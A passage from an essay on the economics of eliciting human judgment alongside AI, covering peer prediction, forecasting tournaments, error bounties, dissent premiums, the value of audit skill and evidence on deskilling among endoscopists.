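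The proof relies on the sponsor seeing only reports. If low-effort signals are related to one another in the same way as careful judgments would be, the sponsor can't tell them apart and pays the same for both, even though careful judgments take more effort. The theorem doesn't imply that honesty always pays less. According to Gao and colleagues, some experiments with peer prediction found truthful reporting, while one found that participants coordinated on uninformative answers.

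Their remedy is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a flat rate for the rest. If a fraction s of essays is checked, a grader will read carefully when s times the extra reward she expects from reading a checked essay exceeds the cost of her effort. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, reading raises her chance of a match to 80%, a match with a correct teaching assistant earns $50, and reading costs $1. Reading then adds $5 to her expected reward on a checked essay, so she will read if more than one essay in five is checked.

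Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, for every peer-prediction method they knew of. Peer prediction gives people a reason to do whatever others do, so when the others all use the low-effort signal, the checks must also overcome the incentive to match them. A system that relied on checks alone worked well over three years in a large class.

When the AI is more accurate than the graders, however, they may not read the essays even if every one is checked. If the AI is right 90% of the time and graders 80%, the AI's answer remains the best guess whatever a grader finds, so reading never improves her chance of a match. Her evidence is still useful, because it should raise her confidence in the AI's answer to 97% if she agrees with it and lower it to 69% if she disagrees. To reward that evidence, the sponsor has to ask for probabilities and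 score them relative to the AI's. If an assistant checks one essay in five, paying about $69 per unit of logarithmic score would cover $1 of effort.

### Paying for agreement the AI doesn't predict

Where no trusted evaluator is available, the sponsor can ask the AI the same questions and pay people only for agreement that its answers don't explain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method of this kind for online workers who label data. For two essay graders, it works like this:

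1. The sponsor gets the AI's answer for each essay and sorts the essays by that answer.
2. It counts how often the two graders agree about the same essay.
3. It subtracts how often one grader's answer on one essay matches the other's answer on a different essay with the same AI answer.

Two people who copy the AI agree just as often across different essays as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Two people who read the essays agree more often about the same essay, because both respond to features of it that the AI missed. With the 90% AI, the average scores are:

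| Sponsor pays for | Both read | One reads, one copies | Both copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the same essay | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, minus agreement across any two essays | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The same, minus agreement across essays with the same AI answer | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule makes reading the essay a grader's best choice. It also helps the sponsor choose which essays to send to an expert. The ones to send are those where two honest graders both contradict the AI, because the AI is wrong on 64% of them, compared with 10% overall.

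The reward is small and shrinks as the AI improves. To cover $1 of effort, a sponsor must pay about $15 per point when the AI is 90% accurate and $140 when it is 99% accurate. The rule also rewards graders for reporting what they saw in the essay, even when the AI's answer would be a better final grade. A sponsor who also wants accurate final grades has to collect them separately from the graders' observations.

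Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of two AI-written answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied an AI, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often an original worker scored higher than a cheater; chance would give 0.5.

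When the AI copiers and the sponsor both used GPT-4, the method scored 0.85 on the comparisons, against 0.70 for the best of four alternatives. Its lead on the comments was small, at 0.94 against 0.92 for offensiveness. Its main advantage was reliability. In the worst tenth of trials on the comparisons, it scored 0.77 or less, while the alternatives scored 0.45 or less, so in those trials the alternatives rated cheaters above honest workers more often than not. Older methods often do better when cheaters only guess or repeat the most common label.

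The experiment tested detection and paid no worker under the formula, so it doesn't show that the payments would make people work harder. It also doesn't show that today's workers see much that today's models miss, because the models tested are now old and some of the original workers may have been cheating.

The repair can fail in several ways:

- **The sponsor uses a different AI.** In the tests, AI answers were often still related to human ones after the researchers allowed for another model's answers. Using the same model reduced the overlap but didn't remove it, because a model can answer differently each time.
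- **People mix the AI's answers with their own.** The method's weaker guarantee covers people who do honest work on some questions and copy or guess on the rest. Someone who does the work and then blends the two answers strategically can sometimes earn more than an honest worker.
- **People share another cheap signal.** If everyone judges essays by their length and the AI doesn't, agreement about length looks like independent evidence.
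- **The AI already knows what people know.** Honest workers then agree no more than the AI's answers predict, and they earn nothing.

### Do human forecasters still add information?

Leading AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The prediction platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far from statistically significant. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result, though its human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

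People can still improve a forecast when they are only as accurate as the AI. If two teams score equally well but disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than either team's under both the logarithmic and the quadratic rule. In the spring tournament, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions but lost by larger margins on many of the others, according to Metaculus, so the teams clearly disagreed. The gain from averaging may be small, though. If two teams' forecasts are always ten percentage points apart, averaging improves the quadratic score by only 0.0025, and some of that could come from canceling random errors instead of combining different evidence.

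Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a formula for what one forecast adds to another. Let e be the first forecast's error (the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0) and d the second forecast minus the first. Under the quadratic rule, the best mixture of the two improves on the first by

(average of d·e)² / (average of d²).

A copier has d = 0 and adds nothing. Someone who disagrees at random also adds nothing, because their disagreements are unrelated to the errors.

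Tiwari and colleagues used the formula to ask what AI adds to existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four AI models had an average error 25% larger than that of the existing forecasts after those were corrected for systematic bias. Combining all the sources still reduced the error by 3.4%. The models were fairly small and couldn't search for news. The models' corrections were larger where fewer people had taken part in the market or crowd.

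Prediction markets provide the best evidence that people still add something. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market's average quadratic error was 0.176, compared with 0.217 for the best of four AI models. A forecast weighted 80% to the market and 20% to the models had an error of 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several models had about twice the market's error, even after allowing for the market's ability to update continuously. It attributes the gap to traders who choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly and react to one another.

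Not every market does as well. In an earlier test, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that market prices added nothing to its AI system's forecasts on one set of questions. On a set from more actively traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, but the best mixture of the two gave the AI about a third of the weight. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) ran markets on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Markets that combined people and AI had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while those with people alone did best in psychology.

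A market's advantage over AI models is an imperfect measure of what people know independently of AI, because traders can use AI too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, and he thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. When he wrote, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first.

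The prizes for this work are modest. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers bot developers $175,000 a year, including $50,000 for each main tournament. The fall 2026 Metaculus Cup, open to new and experienced forecasters, has a prize pool of $5,000. If a piece of evidence costs $20 to gather, the Cup's pool would cover 250 pieces across all participants and questions. People who forecast for interest or reputation may gather more than the money would justify.

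Metaculus ranks participants by their scores relative to one another, which reduces the reward for copying but doesn't remove it. Under the logarithmic rule, the average of everyone's forecasts scores at least as well as the average forecaster, so someone who could copy that average would still benefit. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. To remove the reward for copying, a sponsor has to compare people with the best forecast they could get for free.

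Hiding forecasts also preserves information. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their AI models the existing forecast first, the models added only about half as much to it as when it was hidden. A sponsor could hide the AI's forecast from people too, but if it pays them based on how they do relative to that forecast, they will lose money whenever the AI has better information. The sponsor could instead ask people for their evidence first, combine it with the AI's forecast by a fixed formula, and pay them according to how much the combination improves on the AI's forecast alone.

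## Do bounties for errors and rewards for dissent work?

A sponsor that can't score forecasts may still be able to pay for mistakes that people find. Under an *error bounty*, someone who reports a mistake earns money only if the sponsor confirms it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has run a famous one for his books. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026), he credits the first reader to find an error with $2.56, one "hexadecimal dollar", at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe. Readers don't look for these errors for the money. A sponsor whose bounty lacks the charm of Knuth's has to pay enough to make searching worth people's time.

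### What a bounty has to cover

If p is the chance that a search ends in a confirmed find, B the bounty and c the cost of searching, a search pays when

p·B > c.

In the example of the AI that gives 1,000 business owners the same tax advice, an outside accountant could look for a mistake. The search would take $100 worth of her time and catch 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, her chance of finding a mistake, p, is 8%, and the bounty has to be more than $1,250 for the search to be worth her time. At a 1% error rate it has to be more than $12,500, and at 0.1% more than $125,000.

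The sponsor's average payout stays at about $100 per search because it pays the larger bounties less often. Even a $125,000 bounty is small compared with the $5 million that a mistake would cost the owners together. The arrangement is harder on the accountant. At a 1% error rate, 124 of every 125 searches earn her nothing, so she needs savings or another income.

A large bounty also attracts several searchers, but only the first to report a mistake gets paid. Suppose the bounty is $5,000, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and everyone who finds the mistake is equally likely to report it first.

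| Searchers | Chance of catching a mistake, if they search independently | Average winnings each | Chance of catching it, if all run the same AI tool | Average winnings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $400 | 80% | $400 |
| 2 | 96% | $240 | 80% | $200 |
| 3 | 99.2% | $165 | 80% | $133 |
| 4 | 99.8% | $125 | 80% | $100 |

Either way, up to four people can cover their costs. If they search independently, the extra three raise the chance of catching a mistake by 20 percentage points, which is well worth $300 to the owners. If they all run the same tool, the $300 buys nothing because the sponsor receives the same report four times.

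### Bounties for bias and for faulty research

In 2021 Twitter held what Tech Brew (2021) describes as the first bounty competition for algorithmic bias. Twitter gave entrants the code of a program for cropping pictures and about a week to look for bias in it (Twitter, 2021). The prizes totaled $7,000. The Next Web (2021) reports that Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the program could amplify social expectations of beauty.

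That was a lot of information for very little money. But unpaid users had already found the best-known fault, a preference for white faces over Black ones, and Twitter had stopped using the program because of it. A company may be less eager to pay people to find faults in a product it still sells.

A longer-running scheme in science, described by Elson, Hussey and colleagues in *ERЯOR*, pays investigators to look for errors in highly cited papers, including their data and code. Investigators earn more for finding worse errors. Authors who agree to an examination also get paid if their work proves reliable, which gives them some reason to cooperate.

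The project pays reviewers a fee as well as a bounty for errors. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* quotes a *Nature* report that reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus for errors, up to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Reviewers who find nothing still get paid, so the project also pays for the knowledge that a paper is sound, which a bounty alone never does. The drawback is that the sponsor has to choose the papers and trust the reviewers to look hard.

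The project plans to review 100 papers over four years, according to Dementia Researcher, and its budget of 250,000 francs allows an average of 2,500 francs per paper. One aim is to estimate whether such checks are worth their cost, taking into account, for example, later grants that build on flawed research. The design is promising, but there is little evidence that it works until those estimates arrive.

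Asking for corrections without paying may produce very few. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, writes that an anonymous form for reporting errors in his papers drew only one report, which led to a published correction. He then set aside half of a fellowship grant to pay people for finding errors. This evidence is anecdotal. Arslan is one of the researchers behind the larger project, and even many reports would have been better evidence about his readers than about his papers' accuracy. But his experience is consistent with the fact that few people will read a stranger's code without pay.

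### When AI writes the reports

Software companies have paid for reports of security flaws for years, and their experience shows how cheap AI affects bounties. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data with many billions of installations. In slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains that the bounty was originally meant to encourage people to spend the time and energy it took to find flaws.

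Then people started submitting reports written by language models. One that Stenberg analyzes in the slides was about a function that didn't exist and included a made-up record of a crash. According to LWN, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, and its disclosure policy now rules out any reward.

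The false reports mostly stopped, but the total number of reports stayed high. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in May as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were of much higher quality than before. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. His weekly letter of October 24, 2026 records about ten reports a day for a stretch in October.

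The better quality may have come from ending payments or from AI models improving over the same months, and the case can't separate the two causes. Google offers a rough comparison, since it was still paying for reports of flaws in its open-source software. It stopped accepting most such reports on October 1, 2026, because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. That fits the idea that money attracts guesses, but some of the invalid submissions may not have been guesses. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that some of the reports Google complained about in March identified real coding mistakes in places where they did little harm.

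Accurate reports also take work to confirm. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl reports of 45 supposed security flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and applying its suggested fix without checking would have introduced the flaw it described.

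The slides also quote Contrast Security, a software security company, which estimated the cost of such an imbalance. An AI scan of one large program produced 3,560 findings for $315, or about 9 cents each. Having an engineer spend half an hour reviewing each finding would cost $128,000, or about $36 each.

At those prices, a bounty encourages guessing. If the reward is $5,000 and sending a report costs nothing extra, a finding that costs 9 cents is worth submitting even if only one in 56,000 is right. The sponsor would then spend about $2 million on reviews for every error it confirmed. In general, each confirmed error costs the sponsor B + v/q, where B is the reward, v is the cost of a review and q is the share of reports that are right.

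Sponsors have tried to raise q or lower v:

- Google demanded stronger proof in March and stopped rewarding some minor flaws. Since the October pause it has pointed researchers to other programs, including one that pays for security improvements.
- Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open, as Ticong (2026) describes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
- curl now handles less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a "survival strategy".

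Another option is a deposit that the reporter loses if the report is wrong. With a $5,000 bounty, a $36 deposit would cover the cost of the review, but it would still be worth sending reports with a 1-in-140 chance of being right. Discouraging reports with less than a 1-in-10 chance would take a deposit of about $560. Reporters would also have to trust a sponsor that keeps their money whenever it rejects a report, so an outside referee might have to judge the reports.

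In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth announced that he would set aside error reports sent after November 25 until he had posted updated lists of known errors. Readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent ones repeated errors already reported. He insists on checking everything himself, so a bigger budget wouldn't help him keep up.

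Duplicate reports matter when bounties are meant to catch shared errors in AI advice, because searchers who run the same few models will tend to miss the same mistakes. A sponsor could run those models itself, publish the results, and pay outsiders only for errors not already listed. This would reduce duplicates and direct the money to evidence the models lack, much as subtracting the AI's score does for forecasts.

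Confirming an error would still be harder than in software. A programmer can often prove a flaw by making the program crash, and AI now writes such demonstrations easily. Someone who claims that the sepsis program misses patients on a certain drug can't prove it so simply.

### Paying people to disagree

A sponsor that can't confirm errors could pay people a premium for choosing what others don't. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) examines when such a premium leads people to gather evidence. In the model, people choose one at a time between two actions. Each person sees all the earlier choices and can buy evidence before choosing. A person gains from being right and also gets a premium, which is larger when fewer earlier people made the same choice.

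The model can easily be extended to include an AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, everyone so far has followed it, and being right is worth $100. The next person can get a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The table shows the premium she would earn for being the first to reject the AI's answer.

| Premium | What she does without evidence | If her signal supports the AI | If it contradicts the AI | What the signal is worth to her |
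|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Follows | Follows | Follows | $0 |
| $70 | Follows | Follows | Rejects | $3.80 |
| $80 | Either | Follows | Rejects | $7.20 |
| $85 | Rejects | Follows | Rejects | $3.90 |
| $100 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | $0 |

Evidence is worth buying only if it could change her decision, and it is worth most when she is indifferent between the two answers. Without a premium for rejecting the AI's answer, she joins the cascade and follows the AI. With an $80 premium, her expected payoff is $90 whether she follows the AI or rejects it ($10 plus the premium), so even a modest signal is enough to decide her choice.

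The premium also changes as people choose. With a maximum premium of $100, the first people reject the AI's answer whatever they know, so others learn nothing from their choices. But each rejection reduces the premium for rejecting. Once one person in ten has rejected the answer, following it earns an expected $90 for accuracy and a $10 premium, while rejecting it earns an expected $10 for accuracy and a $90 premium. Both total $100, so people are indifferent again, and the signal is worth $7.20. Because the premium for disagreeing grows as agreement spreads, it can also restart the search for evidence after a long run of agreement.

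With a maximum premium of $50, nobody looks for evidence, because rejecting the AI earns only $60 even if everybody else follows it. A $70 premium works at 90% confidence but fails if the AI is right 97% of the time. People would then need a premium of about $87 to act on a contrary signal. As confidence approaches certainty, the premium needed approaches the full value of being right.

Ivanik and Lukyanov prove exactly when the group's shared belief is sure to end up at the truth, wherever it starts. At every level of confidence short of certainty, a person whom popularity has brought as close to indifference as the premium allows must have access to some evidence that is worth more to them than it costs. The result assumes that any fixed charge for buying evidence fades away over time, and that each new choice moves the measure of popularity by less and less, but never so little that popularity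 gets stuck.

For evidence with normally distributed errors, the condition is that the maximum premium is at least as large as the value of being right, and that weaker evidence with a quarter of the precision costs less than half as much.

If the fixed charge never fades, people eventually stop buying evidence, however large the premium is. In the paper's example, which has no AI, two answers start out equally likely, and each signal is right two-thirds of the time and costs 5% of the value of being right.

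| Maximum premium, as a share of the value of being right | Signals bought, on average | Shared belief ends up wrong | Later choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 3.6 | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 7 | 11% | 89% |
| 80% | 10.6 | 6% | 94% |
| 100% | 10.6 | 6% | 89% |
| 200% | 10.6 | 6% | 69% |

Up to a point, a larger premium leads people to gather more evidence and make better decisions. Above about 88%, they gather no more evidence, and some choose the answer they believe is wrong because it pays better. Even if evidence were so easy to get that everyone learned the truth, a premium of twice the value of being right would still lead a quarter of them to choose the wrong answer.

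The scheme can also fail because of how it measures popularity. In one of the paper's examples, the premium has the right size but depends mostly on the latest choice. The first person gathers a little evidence, which moves the shared belief from 50% to 52%, but her choice moves measured popularity from 50% to 90%. For the next person, the reward for differing outweighs anything she could learn, so she gathers no evidence and picks the other answer. The third person switches back, and the choices keep alternating forever, so people are right half the time. If popularity were the plain average of all past choices, the same people would learn the truth and nearly always act on it. A company that rewarded employees for contradicting last week's consensus could see the same endless reversals.

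No experiment has tested these results, and they assume that everyone understands the premium and knows how others respond to it. Ivanik and Lukyanov say that evaluating a real subsidy for minority views would require more, including a way to weigh better beliefs against worse actions.

### Confirmed errors or unconfirmed dissent

A dissent premium pays people to act differently straight away, whereas a bounty doesn't change their decisions until someone has confirmed a mistake. The premium is therefore a poor fit for medicine. In the example with the 90% AI, a person paid $70 to dissent rejects the AI only when her signal contradicts it, but the AI is still right in 79% of those cases, so patients would be harmed for the sake of a better record. The premium is better suited to second opinions, referee reports and investment memos, because someone can read the disagreement before anyone acts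 on it.

The sponsor only has to count choices to award the premium for dissent, so it can be used even where nobody will ever learn the right answer, such as in policy debates. But this also makes it easy to exploit, because someone can ask an AI for a plausible case against the majority view and collect the payment without contributing any evidence. Someone who tries the same thing with an error bounty gets nothing, provided the reviewer can tell that the evidence is missing.

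A sponsor could combine the two by using paid dissent to choose which answers to check for mistakes. With a $70 premium, AI answers rejected by someone with a contrary signal are wrong 21% of the time, compared with 10% for the AI's answers overall. If the accountant's search were just as good at finding mistakes in the rejected answers, the smallest bounty that covered her $100 would fall from $1,250 to about $610. But if the premium rises above $80, people without any evidence start rejecting the AI's answers as well, so rejections become less useful for finding mistakes.

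## Does it pay to become expert enough to audit AI advice?

An error bounty is useless if nobody can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. The expertise needed to do this, *audit skill*, can take years to acquire. A business owner can hire an accountant to check one answer, but only if someone has already decided that becoming an accountant is worthwhile.

Let N be the number of items a person reviews in a year, ε the AI's error rate, Δd the rise in the share of errors they catch once they are trained, and L the loss from each error. The yearly return to audit skill is then

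N × ε × Δd × L.

Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 AI-drafted contracts a year, 2% of them contain a mistake that would cost the client $2,000, and training raises the share of mistakes she catches from 30% to 70%. She then catches 16 more of the 40 mistakes, which is worth $32,000 a year. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the same training is worth $3,200 a year. If she gave up $60,000 in fees and earnings to train, she would need less than two years to recover it at the 2% error rate and about 19 years at 0.2%.

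A low error rate can also eliminate the reviewer's job. At a 2% error rate, a trained reviewer's catches are worth $56,000 a year and an untrained reviewer's $24,000, so a client who has to pay a reviewer $50,000 a year would hire only the trained one. At 0.2%, the trained reviewer saves the client $5,600 a year, so the client would hire neither.

The return on training rises again if more money depends on each contract, or if software can direct the reviewer to the risky ones. Suppose a program flags a tenth of 20,000 contracts, and that tenth contains half of the mistakes. If 0.2% of all the contracts contain a mistake, then 1% of the flagged ones do, and training is worth $16,000 to someone who reads only the flagged contracts. But if the program resembles the AI that drafted the contracts, it will tend to miss the same mistakes, and nobody will read the contracts that contain them.

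People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer reads for about three months between mistakes. If boredom cut her catch rate from 70% to 50%, training would be worth only $1,600. The effect is best known from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, so it may be weaker or stronger for contracts.

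### How much of the return the auditor gets

Clients may not be able to tell a careful audit from a careless one, since both can end with a report that a contract looks fine. Suppose half of all reviewers are trained and clients can't tell which. A year's work is worth $56,000 from a trained reviewer and $24,000 from an untrained one, so clients will pay at most $40,000 for either. Training then adds nothing to a reviewer's pay. If trained reviewers can earn $50,000 in another job, they leave, and clients will pay those who remain no more than $24,000.

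Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults the buyer can't see. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same to happen to AI output itself, with cheap unchecked work driving out verified work.

Better AI makes audit skill less valuable and also harder for clients to detect. Clients could count the mistakes that each reviewer reports. If the AI's error rate is 2%, an untrained reviewer finds about 12 mistakes a year and a trained one about 28, so a client who gave both similar contracts would rarely confuse the two. At 0.2%, they find an average of 1.2 and 2.8 a year, and the untrained reviewer finds at least as many as the trained one in about 29% of years.

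A guarantee would reward a reviewer for her training without requiring clients to judge her skill. At the 2% error rate, a reviewer who has to pay for every mistake she misses loses $24,000 a year if she is trained and $56,000 if she isn't, so she gets the whole $32,000 return to her training. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell such guarantees, and expect the best experts to gather in the few firms rich enough to back them. But a guarantee covers only mistakes that are eventually discovered, and a badly drafted clause may not matter until the parties have a dispute ten years later.

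### Will checking become the scarce input?

Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI makes most work cheap, the limit on what an economy can usefully produce will be people's capacity to check it. In their model, the cost of having an AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t the time before the truth comes out, and S the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a startup was a good bet. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

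A firm pays for verification only if it costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. When AI is cheap and verification is expensive, the firm uses the AI's work unchecked. A shortage of experts can make this worse by raising their wages. If a reviewer with twice the experience checks twice as much work but charges three times as much, each check costs 50% more, so the best-qualified people may be too expensive for the work that needs them most. The paper predicts high pay for auditors mainly where a firm bears the cost of its own mistakes, as in healthcare, finance and defense. Firms have little reason to hire an auditor where the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear.

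The return formula suggests that checking could also be scarce and still pay badly because each reviewer comes across fewer mistakes as AI improves. Suppose AI output grows tenfold while the error rate falls to a tenth. The total number of mistakes stays the same, but a reviewer who can read only 2,000 contracts a year comes across a tenth as many. She earns more only if the stakes rise too, or if better tools let her cover more contracts without missing more mistakes.

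Auditors can also make their own work unnecessary, because their corrections are good training data. An AI trained on them makes fewer of the mistakes the auditors know how to catch. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

The argument is theoretical and depends on human verification staying slow and expensive. The paper acknowledges that some results are much easier to check than to produce, including mathematical proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Contracts and diagnoses can't be checked this way, so the argument that human checkers will be scarce is stronger there.

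### Where future auditors would train

People often learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it. Junior lawyers, for example, draft routine contracts and find out from senior colleagues what they got wrong. If an AI drafts those contracts, the firm saves money now, but in twenty years it may have nobody able to review the AI's work.

In the simplest version of Catalini and colleagues' model, experience settles at the amount of practice people get each year divided by the rate at which experience is lost. If 10% of experience is lost each year and AI takes over 60% of the practice, experience eventually falls by 60%, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. But experience is down only 24% after five years and 52% after twenty. A profession could therefore lose most of its opportunities to practice long before clients noticed a shortage of experts.

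Automation can also reduce how much beginners learn even when they keep their jobs. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models novices who pick up know-how by working beside experts. This know-how is hard to write down, and nobody can verify that an expert has passed it on, so novices and experts can't simply sign a contract for it. Knowledge spreads because the best experts run production and each teach several novices. Better automation of entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can reduce growth and welfare if it moves novices away from those experts.

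As an invented example, suppose one expert knows 100 useful things, another knows 80, and each trains five novices, who learn everything their teacher knows. The new generation knows 90 things on average. If software lets the better expert manage with two novices and the other three move to her colleague, everyone still has a job, but the average falls to 84. Ide also finds that technology raises growth when it lets the best experts work with more novices.

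Some evidence suggests that beginners are already losing work. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) cites a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that job opportunities for young workers had suffered most in the fields most exposed to AI. Gao adds that AI companies were still eagerly hiring people straight out of college for AI research. These findings fit the worry about apprenticeships, but they are at least a year old. They also don't show whether people who check AI work earn more than before, so we can't tell from them whether the market has begun to reward audit skill.

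### Why people might put less effort into learning

Even people who keep their training jobs may learn less. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker whose output depends on the sum of skill, effort and AI help. Each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before, while each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome, so the worker stops at some total, say 10. Without AI, someone with a skill of 6 puts in 4 units of effort. If an AI supplies 3 units of help, the worker puts in only 1 and produces the same amount.

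The damage comes later, because people in the model also build skill through effort. With less effort, fewer of them become skilled enough to produce more than 10, and average output can end up lower than without AI. Aouad and colleagues prove that this shortfall can be arbitrarily large. They assume that workers ignore the effect on their own future skill, and that AI help directly substitutes for skill, which fits writing a contract better than auditing one.

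In another version, the AI sometimes fails and people differ in how well they notice. Those who start with more skill put in more effort and pull further ahead, while others fall back, so the population can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. This would leave some good auditors but fewer people developing the skill to become one.

In Gao's model, students tend either to stop well short of the AI's level or to go well past it. Suppose an AI can attempt the easiest three-quarters of all problems and gets 90% of them right. Learning to solve one of these problems helps a student only in the 10% of cases where the AI would have failed. Learning to solve a problem beyond the AI's range is worth ten times as much, but a student must first learn to solve all the easier ones. When the AI is more accurate, more students stop short of its level, and those who do learn less.

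Temptation could have a similar effect even on people who care about their future. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) consider a junior researcher who learns only by working without AI. Resisting an immediate reward takes effort, which grows with the square of the reward she gives up. Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. A quick project gives her a reward of 1 now if it succeeds, and a slow one is worth 1.5 but its reward comes later.

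- **Without AI**, the slow project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.4² = 0.44 to her and the quick one 0.40. She chooses the slow project and learns from it.
- **With AI, if she is impatient**, she does the quick project with the AI's help for 0.80 and learns nothing.
- **With AI, if she is patient**, she still works alone in order to learn. But resisting the AI now costs so much that the slow project is worth −0.04 and the quick one 0.24, so she switches to the quick one.

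The patient researcher never uses the AI, yet it changes what she works on and leaves her worse off in the first period. Fudenberg and Levine also find cases in which AI encourages learning. Without AI, some people prefer to stay unskilled because their quick projects would usually fail, which makes those projects less tempting. AI makes quick projects tempting for unskilled people too, which removes one reason to stay unskilled.

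### Do experts lose skill they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. Afterward, the doctors did some examinations with the software and some without. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

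In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found any growth of at least 5 millimeters. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors working without AI were less likely to find something after using it than before.

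| Doctors, working without AI | Finds before | Finds after | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill, and its interval for experienced doctors excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate. Beginners detected more growths while the software was on, but the study found no lasting gain for them. The study is weakest in its last phase, when three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations. In a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese center installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good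 at finding adenomas kept their higher detection rates.

None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that changes over time, the season or the mix of patients could explain the Polish result. The doctors there also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that three months was enough for them to forget how to find growths. They may have looked less carefully when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The three studies therefore give only weak support to the idea that AI quickly erodes experts' abilities.

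### Do beginners acquire the skill at all?

The evidence is more worrying for people who are still learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls their problem "never-skilling", meaning that someone fails to develop an ability because AI does the mental work that would have built it.

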